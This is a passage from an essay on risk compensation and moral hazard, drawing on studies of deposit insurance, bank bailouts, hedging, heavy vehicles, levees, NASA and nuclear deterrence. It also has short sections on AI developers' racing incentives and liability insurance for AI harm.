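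Deposit insurance can also reduce risk by preventing runs, a benefit that should matter most in a panic. In *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2012) studied 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries, comparing 2004–2006 with the crisis years 2007–2009. They measured a bank's safety by its z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations its profits would have to fall to wipe out its equity. Their coefficients imply that z-scores in countries with deposit insurance were about 38% lower before the crisis and 25% higher during it. They concluded that the harm from insurance in the good years outweighed its benefit in the crisis.

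If insurance reduced risk in the crisis years and moral hazard raised it in the years before, the offset was above 100%. But this simple average gives extra risk in a calm year the same weight as extra risk in a panic, when one failure can cause others.

The comparison group is also a problem. A country counted as insured only if it had an explicit scheme and had repaid depositors in full the last time a bank failed. The median bank in the sample was in a country with the population and income of the United States, yet fewer than a third of the observations counted as insured. Most American banks therefore seem to be in the uninsured group, although the United States has had federal deposit insurance for decades. Because the crisis began in the United States, part of the apparent stabilizing effect of insurance may be a difference between American banks and others.

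### Guarantees and bailouts

Governments often guarantee banks in the middle of a crisis, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the crisis. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by studying a guarantee that ended for legal reasons in a calm period. Public guarantees had long covered the debts of Germany's savings banks, which local governments own. Private competitors complained that the guarantees were unfair, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to phase them out by 2005.

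Gropp and his co-authors matched data on the savings banks and their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks dropped their riskiest borrowers and became stricter with new ones. The average borrower's z-score, here a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5%, and the average loan shrank by 17.2%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest, although they were safer than before. The changes were larger at savings banks that had been riskier to begin with. German banks that had never had the guarantee did not make these changes, and their borrowers became riskier, probably because of a recession.

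The control group makes this some of the best evidence that guarantees affect lending. But a bank that becomes more careful after losing a guarantee would not necessarily become equally reckless after gaining one. The same limitation applies to the finding that cyclists slowed down when they took off their helmets.

Another study of the same reform, *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found the opposite. Savings banks took more risk after the guarantees ended, because borrowing became more expensive and their future profits were worth less. Gropp and his co-authors accept that a guarantee can either increase or reduce risk-taking. It weakens market discipline, but it also gives a bank cheap funding that it would lose if it failed. Their data on individual borrowers support the first effect, while the second would be stronger at a bank whose creditors were not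 watching it closely anyway.

The American government bailed out over 700 firms in the rescue of 2008 (Duchin and Sosyura, *Did the Bailout Encourage Risk-Taking?*, 2011). In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (2014), Duchin and Sosyura used data on banks' applications for the money and found that the banks that received it went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities.

The bailed-out banks nevertheless looked safer to regulators because their regulatory capital ratios improved, even as their volatility and default risk rose. The banks had mostly moved to riskier assets within the same class, such as from safer mortgages to riskier ones, and the ratios did not reflect this change. In slides titled *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura reported that the increase in asset risk more than offset the reduction in leverage. The banks' average beta, which measures how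 strongly a share moves with the market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009.

This looks like a backfire, but officials chose which banks to support, so the supported banks may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later risk. The banks' motive is also uncertain. They may have expected another rescue, as Duchin and Sosyura's interpretation implies, which would be moral hazard. Or they may have taken more risk because the new capital made them feel able to absorb losses, which would be risk compensation. These motives are hard to distinguish using balance sheets.

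Del Viva and colleagues later studied a longer period, from 1980 to 2014. According to Esade's *Risky business*, they also found that bailouts encouraged risk-taking and made bank shares more like lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain.

### Capital rules, premiums, supervision and licences

A capital rule limits moral hazard by making the owners risk more of their own money. In the example above, the owners gain from the gamble as long as equity is below 20. If equity is 30 and deposits are 70, the safe loans leave them with 30. The gamble leaves them with either 50 or nothing, an average of 25, so they would refuse it.

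Real capital rules use formulas to set how much equity each type of asset requires, and banks can look for risks the formulas don't capture. In *Bailed out banks issued riskier loans* (2011), Sosyura pointed out that the simplest way for a bank to take more risk would have been to lend more to everyone. He and Duchin suggest that bailed-out banks instead chose riskier loans of the same kind because this did not hurt their capital ratios.

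Owners can also weaken a bank by taking money out of it. If the bank in the example pays them a dividend of 4 before the gamble, they keep that money whatever happens, and the bank has less equity to absorb a loss. *Payout Restrictions and Bank Risk Shifting* models a limit on such payments and predicts that it would make the bank's debt safer and its shares less valuable.

An insurance premium discourages risk-taking only if it rises with risk. Suppose the owners in the example pay a flat premium of 1 from their own pockets. This reduces their payoff by 1 whether or not they gamble, so they still prefer the gamble. If the insurer instead charges nothing for safe loans and 12.5 for the gamble, the owners expect to make nothing from gambling and 5 from the safe loans.

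American banks paid deposit insurance premiums at a flat rate until 1993, when a reform linked them to risk. Even then, most banks paid nothing from 1996 to 2006, because the insurance funds had reached their target size. To set the right premium, the insurer needs to know the value and volatility of a bank's assets, which the bank has good reason to present favourably. Some risks, such as that of rising interest rates, also affect many banks at once. Such a risk may cause almost no failures for decades and then threaten much of the industry, so past losses are a poor guide to the right premium.

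Flat premiums also make safe banks pay for risky ones. Kansas let state banks choose whether to join its scheme, and by 1920 those that stayed out had capital equal to 17% of assets, compared with 13% for those that joined. Calomiris and Jaremski found that insurance had less effect on risk-taking in Kansas than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where state banks had to join. They attribute this to the lack of a large subsidy from safe banks.

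Supervisors can respond to risks that a formula misses. Anginer and co-authors scored countries on their supervisors' legal powers, such as replacing a bank's managers or stopping its dividends. Where those powers were strong, full deposit coverage was not associated with greater risk to the banking system before the crisis, and was associated with lower risk during it. Full coverage was associated with greater risk in both periods where the powers were weak. This is encouraging, but the score doesn't measure whether supervisors used their powers, and countries with strong supervisors may have had other advantages.

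A valuable licence can also discourage a bank's owners from gambling. If the licence is worth 20 in future profits and the owners lose it when the bank fails, the safe loans are worth 5 + 20 = 25 to them. The gamble is worth 12.5 plus half of 20, or 22.5, so they would choose the safe loans. They would gamble if the licence were worth less than 15.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. He hypothesised that growing competition had made licences less valuable, which left owners with less to lose. He tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, and found that banks whose shares were valued more highly relative to their assets held more capital and appeared less likely to default.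 Later studies had mixed results. A high share price may also reflect good management, which could make a bank both more profitable and more careful. And protecting the value of licences by limiting competition would make customers pay more for loans and earn less on deposits.

### Hedging

Hedging differs from deposit insurance because a firm that hedges still bears the consequences of its other risks. An airline that fixes the price of its fuel is protected from price rises, but nobody will repay its lenders if it buys too many aircraft. The airline is showing risk compensation if it responds to that protection by borrowing or investing more.

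Suppose an energy company earns 100 in an average year. The weather can move its earnings up or down by 30, and everything else can move them by another 20. In the worst year it earns 50, so it can safely commit to debt payments of 50 a year. It then buys a contract that removes the weather risk, which raises its worst-year earnings to 80. If it keeps its debt payments at 50, it has a safety margin of 30. Borrowing more until the payments reach 65 uses up half of that margin. If the payments reach 80, the company is as close to default as it was before it bought the contract.

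Studies suggest that companies use some of the room hedging gives them to take on more risk. John Graham and Daniel Rogers found that American firms that hedged more also carried more debt, which brought them tax savings. Firms that hedge more may differ from others in other ways, but Francisco Pérez-González and Hayong Yun had a better test. Contracts that pay out in unusually warm or cold weather became available in the late 1990s, and were most useful to energy firms whose earnings had long depended on the weather. Those firms then borrowed and invested more, and their market value rose.

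Total risk nevertheless seems to fall when most ordinary companies hedge. Wayne Guay studied firms that had just begun to hedge with derivatives and found that their overall risk declined. This suggests that extra risk-taking offsets only part of the protection, although the firms chose when to start and may also have become more cautious in other ways. The extra activity can be a benefit, as with the older drivers who travelled more after getting a warning system. A company that can safely borrow more may build something useful with the money.

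Banks may offset more of the safety gain. Sinan Cebenoyan and Philip Strahan found that banks that managed their credit risk by both buying and selling loans held less capital than other banks and lent a larger share of their assets to businesses, which is relatively risky. These banks were less risky than others with the same size, capital and lending, but Cebenoyan and Strahan concluded that better risk management would probably make credit easier to get without making banks safer. That implies an offset near 100%. Banks also have insured deposits, so their response may include moral hazard as well as risk compensation.

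### The American bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, Signature Bank two days later and First Republic on 1 May. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bank had about $15 billion in unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity. Its regulatory capital still looked adequate, because the rules allowed it to leave these losses out.

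The bank had also dropped hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank's managers had focused on short-term profits and on the danger that rates would fall. Erica Jiang and colleagues found that most American banks made little use of interest-rate hedges, and that some of those with the most fragile funding also reduced their hedges in 2022 while rates were rising. Removing a hedge let a bank report higher profits and gain if rates fell, while creditors and the insurer would bear much of the loss if rates didn't fall. Jiang and her co-authors compare this to gambling for resurrection, though poor judgement could also explain it.

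Over 90% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor in each type of account. Uninsured depositors had good reason to watch the bank, but they did not restrain it while it was building up its bond holdings. After it announced a loss, they withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to take out about $100 billion more the next. This market discipline came too late to prevent the risk-taking, and the sudden withdrawals destroyed the bank.

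The government then protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those above the insurance limit. Shareholders lost their investment and senior managers lost their jobs, so the rescue did not directly reward the people who had taken the risks. But it gave large depositors at other banks a reason to expect the same treatment, which could lead them to monitor their banks less closely. Moral hazard theory predicts this effect, but it is hard to measure because many of these depositors also moved money to very large banks after the failures.

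In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also faulted its own supervisors, who had identified serious weaknesses and not forced the bank to fix them quickly. It said that looser rules for banks of this size and less assertive supervision had contributed. Supervisory powers like those Anginer and co-authors counted are evidently not enough if supervisors hesitate to use them.

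In July 2023, US regulators proposed requiring banks with at least $100 billion in assets to count unrealized losses on some of their securities when calculating capital. Banks fought the wider package of rules, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a much softer version. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance scheme, used a special charge on banks with large uninsured deposits to recover the cost of about $16 billion for protecting the uninsured depositors.

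The FDIC also reviewed the insurance limit and warned that unlimited coverage would remove the reason for runs but could encourage banks to take more risk. It preferred to raise the limit mainly for accounts that businesses use for wages and bills. A company cannot easily split its payroll among dozens of banks, and losing the money could stop it from paying its staff. Extra coverage for these accounts would prevent much of the damage from a run, while investors with large savings would still have a reason to watch their bank.

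## When the added risk falls on other people

A device can leave its user safer while making other people worse off. Suppose a device halves a driver's risk of injury in each crash, and the driver then has 20% more crashes. The driver's total risk, as a share of what it was before, is

0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6

which is a fall of 40%. The expected fall was 50%, so the driver's offset is only 20%. The device does nothing for pedestrians. If the driver also hits them 20% more often, their risk rises by 20%. The offset formula does not apply to them, since there was no expected reduction to offset.

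Whether total harm rises depends on how many people are in each group. If crashes used to injure 100 drivers and 30 pedestrians a year, they now injure 60 drivers and 36 pedestrians, and the combined offset is 32%. If they used to injure 100 drivers and 250 pedestrians, they now injure 60 and 300. The total rises from 350 to 360, which is a backfire, even though drivers are much safer.

Pedestrians are third parties, who are exposed to the risk but neither chose it nor gained the protection. Seat belts do not seem to harm third parties much, since Cohen and Einav found no detectable rise in deaths outside the car. Vehicle weight affects them much more clearly.

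### Heavier vehicles

In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2002), White used police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 to estimate what would happen if cars replaced all light trucks (pickups and vans) in the United States. Each year, crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in smaller vehicles would fall by 3,695, while crashes that killed former truck occupants would rise by 1,435. Light trucks therefore caused about 2.6 crashes that killed other people for each fatal crash they spared their own occupants.

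For sport utility vehicles (SUVs), White's ratio was only 0.44, which would make them a net benefit. But this figure assumes about 4.2 million SUV crashes a year, while a footnote in the same paper gives 580,000, which would raise the ratio to roughly 3.5. The SUV estimates are also imprecise, because the sample of two-vehicle crashes included only 16 that killed SUV occupants. The published version, *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004), gives a ratio of at least 4.3 for large vehicles in general.

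*Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) measured the effect of weight itself, using vehicle identification numbers to look up the weights of 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions in eight states. When the other vehicle was 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier, the chance that someone in the struck vehicle died was 47% higher. The published version (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) gives a range of 40% to 50% and estimates the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year.

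In one version of the 2011 analysis, an extra 1,000 pounds reduced the chance of a death in the heavier vehicle by about 0.10 percentage points per collision and raised it in the other vehicle by the same amount. If both drivers buy heavier vehicles, the two effects roughly cancel, and both drivers have paid for more steel and fuel. A driver who then goes back to a light car while the other doesn't is at greater risk, which is why White and others call this an arms race.

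Most of this harm is not risk compensation. Anderson and Auffhammer compared outcomes once two vehicles had collided, so the 47% would apply even if drivers of heavy vehicles were as careful as everyone else. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, heavier pairs were no more likely to have a death, which suggests that drivers of heavy vehicles were not simply having worse crashes. The result also held when the researchers controlled for make and model, and when they used only weight differences due to the number of passengers.

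Changed behaviour could add to the physical harm by making collisions more frequent. White calculated that SUVs and light trucks had about 0.040 crashes a year per registered vehicle, compared with 0.034 for cars. Their drivers may take more risks because they feel protected, or drive faster without noticing because they sit higher above the road. But heavy vehicles also take longer to stop, and careless drivers may be more likely to buy them. The crash rates don't show how much each of these factors contributes, so there is only weak evidence that drivers of heavy vehicles compensate, despite strong evidence that the vehicles endanger other people.

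### What displacement requires

Risk compensation shifts risk onto third parties only when the protection covers the person who takes the extra risk and not the people around them. Better brakes can protect a pedestrian as well as the driver, so the pedestrian may still be safer if the driver speeds up a little. A seat belt doesn't protect the pedestrian, so any extra speed puts the pedestrian at greater risk.

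Two further conditions are that the protected person controls how much danger others face, as drivers do when they choose their speed, and that the law doesn't make that person pay for the harm. The owners of an insured bank are in this position when the deposit insurer bears the losses from their gambles.

A driver who had to pay for every death they caused would consider other people's safety when choosing a vehicle. White argues that American law makes drivers pay little of this cost. Drivers usually owe damages only if they were negligent, and courts hold drivers of heavy trucks to the same standard of care as drivers of small cars. In states with no-fault systems, people in the lighter vehicle bear their own losses, which are larger.

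Even drivers who are liable often cannot pay. Anderson and Auffhammer note that the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million in 2008 dollars, while only 7% of American families had a net worth above $1 million in 2001. Most states required $25,000 or less of liability insurance per person injured. Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, estimated that a light truck imposes $2,444 in accident costs on others over its lifetime. A buyer who had to pay that amount up front might choose a smaller vehicle, but the threat of a lawsuit after a fatal crash is a much weaker deterrent.

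### Better alignment protects outsiders too

Unlike a seat belt, better alignment could protect the public as well as the developer. If the developer responds by building or deploying more capable systems, the public may lose only part of that protection.

Suppose better alignment halves the chance that each deployed system causes a serious accident, and the developer deploys 50% more systems. If accidents rise in proportion to the number of systems, the total risk is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was. The risk to outsiders falls by 25% instead of 50%, while the developer keeps the revenue from the extra systems. Customers may benefit too, but many of the people exposed to the remaining risk will never use the product.

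Outsiders could be worse off if the extra capability creates dangers that alignment does not reduce. A system that follows its developer's intentions might still help a criminal who finds a way to misuse it. If misuse also rises in proportion to deployment, that risk goes up by 50%, as the pedestrian's risk rose in the first example. No study has measured a developer's response of this kind, so this remains conjecture for AI.

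### Splitting the incentive to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much of this danger companies would ignore. In the model, three companies race from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Getting ahead improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

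Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a company would accept it. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a company because it gets its profits earlier, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve. The company counts only one-third of the hazard its speed adds, since the other two bear the rest. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if this reduces the hazard by at least

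3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25%

Gan splits this figure into 0.25% for discounting (the preference for earlier profits), 0.50% for the hazard externality (the part of the added hazard that falls on the other companies) and 7.5% for the contest. If a common rule set one speed for all three companies, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because one of them would win the prize at any speed.

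This split makes the hazard externality look less important than it is, because it also triples the effect of the prize. If each company counted all the hazard its own research added, the figure would fall from 8.25% to 2.75%, even with the contest unchanged. Gan's calculations of the chance of catastrophe show how much both forces matter:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
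|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest before the hazard externality closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. When Gan instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe in the race, the average drops to 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for more than half of the gap.

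These figures come from assumptions, not measurements. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that spending. The 7.5% is therefore what discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. No contest strength produces the assumed spending if the race lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%.

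The model also makes other simplifications. Each company picks one research share and keeps it throughout, and always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. Computing power grows at a set rate, and having more of it overall does not speed up safety research. Revenue from customers during the race does not affect the companies' choices.

The model also leaves out harm to the rest of the world. Its companies fear a catastrophe only because it would destroy their own profits, and even the common rule ignores everyone else's losses. Counting those losses would strengthen the case for slowing down. The model also omits what customers would gain from faster progress, and including that would weaken the case.

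Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much of a safety gain the companies would use up by moving faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%, which offsets about 26% of the gain. For larger improvements, the offset is as high as 34%. Outsiders in this model lose some of the benefit but are still safer than before, unlike the pedestrians in the first example.

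### Liability and insurance for AI harm

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, a company deciding whether to deploy a riskier system would count the public's losses as its own. This can work when the company has enough money to pay. Semafor reported in October 2025 that a judge had given preliminary approval to a settlement in which Anthropic would pay authors $1.5 billion, partly from its own funds. An expense that large gives a company a reason to avoid similar harm in future.

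The incentive weakens when the loss exceeds what the company can pay, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets runs a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. It would refuse to spend $500 million a year to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent twice that much expected harm.

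Compulsory insurance could close this gap. If an insurer covered the full $100 billion and charged a premium equal to the expected harm, the company would pay $1 billion a year without the precaution and nothing with it, so it would take the precaution. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and that compulsory insurance can improve results. An insurer may also take account of harm that its customers ignore. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a company that insures a whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing one house than the house's owner does.

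Insurance can also make a company less careful, as it did with banks. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to control risk outweigh this effect. The insurer has to notice when a developer becomes more reckless, and then raise the premium, demand changes or refuse cover. That is difficult for a new technology, and EconoFact notes that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses.

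The size of the possible losses is a larger difficulty. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, even by combining several policies. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much themselves, so insurance would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem for them. Neither liability nor commercial insurance would cover all the losses from a disaster that cost more than such a company was worth, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

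Actual cover is much smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. This would leave the losses with the company and its investors, which creates better incentives than passing them to an insurer, but it would not enable the company to pay for a larger disaster. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warned that insurers seemed ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when business policies were renewed.

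Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they jointly own. For disasters too large for any private insurer, he suggests that the government could charge developers a premium based on risk and spend the money on safety. This premium would resemble the tax on vehicle weight and mileage that Anderson and Auffhammer consider. Both charge for the danger before any harm occurs, so neither depends on whether the person responsible could pay afterwards. But the premium would be harder to set, because a vehicle's weight is easy to measure, while the government would have to estimate the chance that a new AI system causes a disaster.

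## Whether organizations and governments compensate as individuals do

A driver with better brakes notices the improvement, decides to go faster, saves time and bears the risk of a crash. In a company or a government, these roles usually belong to different people. At a chemical plant, an engineer may know that a new alarm works well, while a manager decides whether to raise production, shareholders earn the extra profit, and workers and neighbours get hurt in an accident.

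Compensation could be weaker or stronger in organizations than in individuals. A plant manager who never hears about a safety alarm won't raise production because of it. But a manager who does know about the alarm has less reason to hold back than a driver would, because the harm would fall on someone else.

Written rules, rather than how safe people feel, can also determine the response to a safety measure. A speed limit on a railway line stops a train driver from offsetting better brakes by going faster, however safe the driver feels. Other rules make the response automatic. American homeowners with a mortgage generally have to buy flood insurance if the government's maps put their house in a high-risk zone. When the government accredits a levee, it removes the land behind the levee from that zone, so the requirement ends whether or not anyone feels safer.

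### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

Organizations can also become more dangerous when nothing has made the people in them feel safer. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from a gradual movement towards danger under pressure to cut costs, rather than from several unrelated mistakes happening at once.

Rasmussen pictured staff working in a space with three edges: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and loss of control of the hazard. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. People constantly try small changes in how they do their jobs, and the changes that save money or effort tend to last, so work moves towards loss of control.

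That edge is hard to see because dangerous systems have several layers of defence. Skipping one check usually causes no accident, since the other layers still work. The remaining margin depends on whether people in other departments are skipping checks too. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules. Each decision saved something locally, but the people making them could not see how the decisions combined.

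If a plant's safety equipment stays the same, risk compensation gives no reason to expect a change in behaviour, while Rasmussen's account predicts that risk will rise anyway. The two accounts overlap when engineers add a safety margin, because Rasmussen thought that work would very likely move towards the new safety limit. He cited the Munich research on antilock brakes as an example. But he did not accept Wilde's explanation that people respond to an abstract level of risk. He thought they respond to how controllable the work feels. A redesign could therefore make things worse if it widened the margin but left people less chance to recover after a mistake.

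Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accident investigations. Investigators study companies where work drifted too far, and seldom look at companies that faced the same pressure but kept their safety margins. His account explains how drift can happen, but the accidents do not show how common it is.

### NASA's tolerance of known faults

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and on some flights hot gas eroded the rings. Engineers investigated, added heat-resistant putty and made other repairs. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. In January 1986, a joint failed after a cold night and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

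In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares this accident with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. NASA had known about both faults for years. Damage on one flight was often followed by less damage or none on the next, which convinced engineers they understood the problem. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the standard as normal. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

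NASA's senior managers relied on the project teams for information, so reviews tended to confirm the teams' earlier judgements without anyone having to hide the faults. The agency's internal safety staff depended on it for funding and could not run independent tests.

This differs from risk compensation because NASA's engineers mostly did not think they were taking more risk. Their standard had changed, and they judged each new flight against what they had already accepted. There was also no proven safety improvement for the extra risk to offset.

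NASA's decisions about safety staff come closer to compensation. Before the Challenger accident, the agency cut its safety workforce while increasing the number of flights. The official investigation found that 24 launches without a failure had strengthened NASA leaders' belief that the shuttle was ready for routine service. NASA hired more safety staff after the accident, then cut them again as successful missions accumulated. Vaughan says that these successes made the cuts seem legitimate, but she also blames budget decisions by Congress and the White House. An equally confident agency with more money might have kept its safety staff, so it is unclear how much confidence mattered.

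### Levees and building on flood plains

Governments build levees to keep rivers off their flood plains. Geographers have long suspected that people then build more on the protected land, which puts more property in danger when a flood is too large for the levee.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, combined a national levee database with decades of land-cover maps of the United States. After levees were built, towns on the protected flood plains expanded 62% faster than before, while growth in the surrounding counties sped up by 29%. The flood plain towns therefore expanded about 26% faster than if they had followed the county trend (1.62/1.29 = 1.26). Ding and colleagues interpret this as a change in how people saw the risk, but land-cover maps don't measure beliefs. Their account of the project, *Quantifying the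 interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, also shows counties where growth slowed after a levee was built.

A second study supports a causal effect. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared changes in housebuilding between areas that gained a levee and areas that did not. New levees raised the rate of residential building by more than 50%. The effect shrank over time but lasted for decades.

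Suppose that a town floods once every 25 years on average, and each flood causes $100 million in damage. Its expected loss is $4 million a year. A levee that lets through only one flood per century would reduce this to $1 million if nobody built anything more. If the town eventually has 50% more property than it would have had without the levee, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the offset is

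1 − (2.5 ÷ 3) = 17%

Property would have to quadruple before the levee increased expected flood losses. Georgic and Klaiber's 50% refers to the rate of new building, so the total stock of property would take many years to grow this much. But the rare flood that gets past the levee now costs $150 million, which matters if the town or its insurers can't absorb the loss.

Levees can also move risk without changing anyone's behaviour. Nicholas Pinter's team modelled four sizes of flood on the Mississippi, with and without levees, and included levee failures (*Flood risk can be higher with levees than without them*, 2016). According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the levees prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district studied, but increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them. Pinter adds that raising a levee pushes risk onto people upstream, downstream and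 on the opposite bank. These people are third parties, like those hit by a heavier car.

Sometimes the plan to develop land comes before the levee. Pinter told CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016) that the levees around Natomas, a district of Sacramento, were meant to encourage construction, and that developers took the profits. If so, the officials who approved the levees did so to allow building, rather than becoming bolder after the land became safer. This can be worthwhile if the land is valuable enough, but developers who have sold the houses they built do not pay for the next flood.

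Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws that restricted building on flood plains. The federal flood insurance programme had begun to require local building rules by then, which fits their explanation. Developers may also have already built on the best sites behind many levees, which would produce a similar slowdown. The change still suggests that governments can limit compensation without giving up the protection.

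### Nuclear weapons and smaller wars

Two countries that can each retaliate after a nuclear attack have little reason to start a nuclear war. Glenn Snyder argued in the 1960s that this stability could make them more willing to fight on a smaller scale, because neither would expect a limited clash to turn into a nuclear exchange. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. It amounts to risk compensation by governments, and much of the added danger would fall on soldiers and people who live near the fighting.

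Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of countries and found that the odds of war fell steeply when both had nuclear weapons, but that these weapons allowed more risk-taking in smaller disputes.

Bell and Miller (2015) re-analysed his data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and reached a different conclusion. Earlier work had implied that nuclear-armed pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but Bell and Miller explain in a separate article that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Once they accounted for conflict before the countries acquired nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly more or less likely to fight, either in wars or at lower levels. India and Pakistan illustrate this selection effect. They had fought three wars before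 either tested a nuclear device, so their later clashes do not by themselves show that the weapons made them bolder.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. They attribute this to nuclear states expanding their interests and quarrelling with new opponents. But a later re-analysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found that this result depended on questionable statistical assumptions.

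Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, object that most of the country pairs in such studies are irrelevant. Tanzania and Turkey are unlikely to fight each other, whatever weapons they have, so including them makes nuclear-armed countries look unusually warlike. Including nuclear-armed allies such as France and Britain has the opposite effect. Their figures for 1954–2010 imply that five of the 44 nuclear-armed pairs account for about 86% of the total conflict score, and India and Pakistan alone for 27%. An average across all nuclear-armed pairs is therefore a poor guide to a typical one.

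One study used synthetic control, which combines data from several other pairs of countries to estimate how much two countries would have fought without nuclear weapons. Of the three pairs studied (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States), only one fitted the stability-instability paradox. Three cases are too few to settle the question, but the theory could at least apply to them.

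Most of these studies compare pairs of countries by whether both have nuclear weapons, but Snyder's theory concerns how stable the nuclear balance is. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, therefore compares nuclear-armed states with each other. He concludes that conventional war is much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, which supports the paradox. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier researchers overlooked indirect conflict, and find significantly more of it between nuclear-armed states. Governments may therefore respond through indirect conflict, which a count of direct clashes does not capture.

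Even a clear increase in small conflicts would not prove that governments felt safer. Bailo and Goldsmith discuss a model by Robert Powell in which the danger of nuclear escalation stops a strong country from using its full army, so a weaker opponent can start a limited fight without facing a large conventional response. In this model, Pakistan would be exploiting India's fear of nuclear war, whereas in Snyder's account both sides fear it less. A policy that made escalation less likely would encourage small conflicts if Snyder is right, but could discourage them if Powell's mechanism has the stronger effect.

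### The prospect of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics worry that even discussing it will weaken support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They usually call this moral hazard. Risk compensation is the better term when people support cuts less because they expect geoengineering to protect them, though moral hazard also applies if today's voters leave the harm to later generations.

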